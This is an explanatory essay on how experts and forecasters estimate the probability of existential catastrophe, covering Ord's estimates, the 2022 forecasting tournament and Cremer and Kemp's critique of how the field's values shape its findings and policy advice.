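When data are lacking, researchers often ask experts for probabilities. The best-known figure is Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. It includes about one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord offered these as rough personal judgements. Cremer and Kemp complain that nobody can evaluate the accuracy of these estimates and that the numbers look more scientific than they are. They add that journalists repeatedly report one in six as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

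People often compare risk estimates that refer to different outcomes. The astronomer Martin Rees's figure of one in two by 2100 is three times Ord's, but it covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a single probability of extinction is informative only if its time horizon, evidence, assumptions and outcome are clear.

Newer surveys define their questions more carefully. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting political events over a year or two. The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, did little to narrow the gap. In a later survey by the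 same institute, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median experienced forecaster gave 1 per cent.

A 5 per cent chance over about twenty years is roughly 0.25 per cent a year. The record of peace is consistent with any annual risk up to 3.7 per cent, which is far higher, so we cannot use it to tell whether the experts or the forecasters are closer to the truth. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction, and experts on a danger may have chosen their careers because they already feared it.

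Researchers can at least check forecasts about nearer events. Participants in the tournament also estimated when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.3 per cent that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. This counts against both groups' judgement of AI, especially the superforecasters', but it is weak evidence about their judgement of nuclear war.

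*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review of this kind of work, calls for researchers to choose methods more critically and consult experts in more structured ways. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The method prevents a famous professor from dominating the discussion, but it cannot supply knowledge that no participant has.

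### Whether values shape the results

More broadly, Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's values influence its findings. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which they say combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being). Few people hold all three views, yet definitions based on them put a peaceful world without much new technology in the same category as extinction.

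Critics also argue that the definitions are too vague for different researchers to repeat an assessment and get the same result. If an existential catastrophe is one that destroys most of humanity's potential, researchers need to know how much counts as most and how sure they must be that the loss is permanent.

According to Cremer and Kemp, this affects which dangers get attention. Researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everyone, so they favour AI, about which they can tell a complete story, over climate change, for which there is far more evidence. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much an event adds to the overall danger, given how vulnerable societies are when it happens. For instance, cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere might seem safe on its own, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the world would suddenly warm while people were trying to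 recover.

The 2022 tournament provides some support for their claim about definitions. These are the superforecasters' median estimates for two outcomes by 2100:

| Cause | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% |
| AI | 2% | 0.4% |

The same people rated nuclear war twice as dangerous as AI by one standard and about a fifth as dangerous by the other. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to use the first column, while a longtermist has reason to use the second. A field full of longtermists will therefore tend to put AI first even if its estimates contain no errors.

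The charge about policy is more serious. Ord considers AI the largest danger of the century, but according to *Democratising Risk* he recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that people who think humanity's potential depends on advanced technology are reluctant to consider giving any of it up. They point out that states have given up technology before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty banned such uses of weather modification, apparently with success. States gave up little of value in that case, so it may not be a good guide to AI.

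Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field. Cremer reported in a post about *Democratising Risk* that senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied publicly that they welcomed such criticism. That is reassuring about those funders, but young researchers may still avoid a subject because of what they think funders want. Pelopidas says nuclear scholars avoid subjects in a similar way because of what they think governments want.

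Other readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted claims without arguing for them. One complained that it ignored the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. That case is fairly strong, because a single laboratory can speed up work on a vaccine, while a worldwide ban on a technology needs the consent of every country able to build it. The same reader noted that Cremer and Kemp want more democracy but do not discuss how future generations could take part. A vote among people alive today could be very unfair to people born later, who will live with the results.

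A small research field also may not need to mirror the world's values. Animal welfare researchers care about animals more than most people do, but that is no reason to distrust their measurements of pain. Longtermists can likewise study extinction more than others would. This defence weakens once the research leads to policies such as worldwide surveillance, because even people who reject the values behind those policies would have to live under them.

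Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of catastrophes and of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are good. Researchers can do much of this by publishing a probability for each outcome, as the tournament did, and letting readers decide how much each one matters. Values would still affect which outcomes they choose. For example, a question about the death of a tenth of humanity doesn't distinguish between losses spread across the world and the destruction of nearly all the peoples of one continent.
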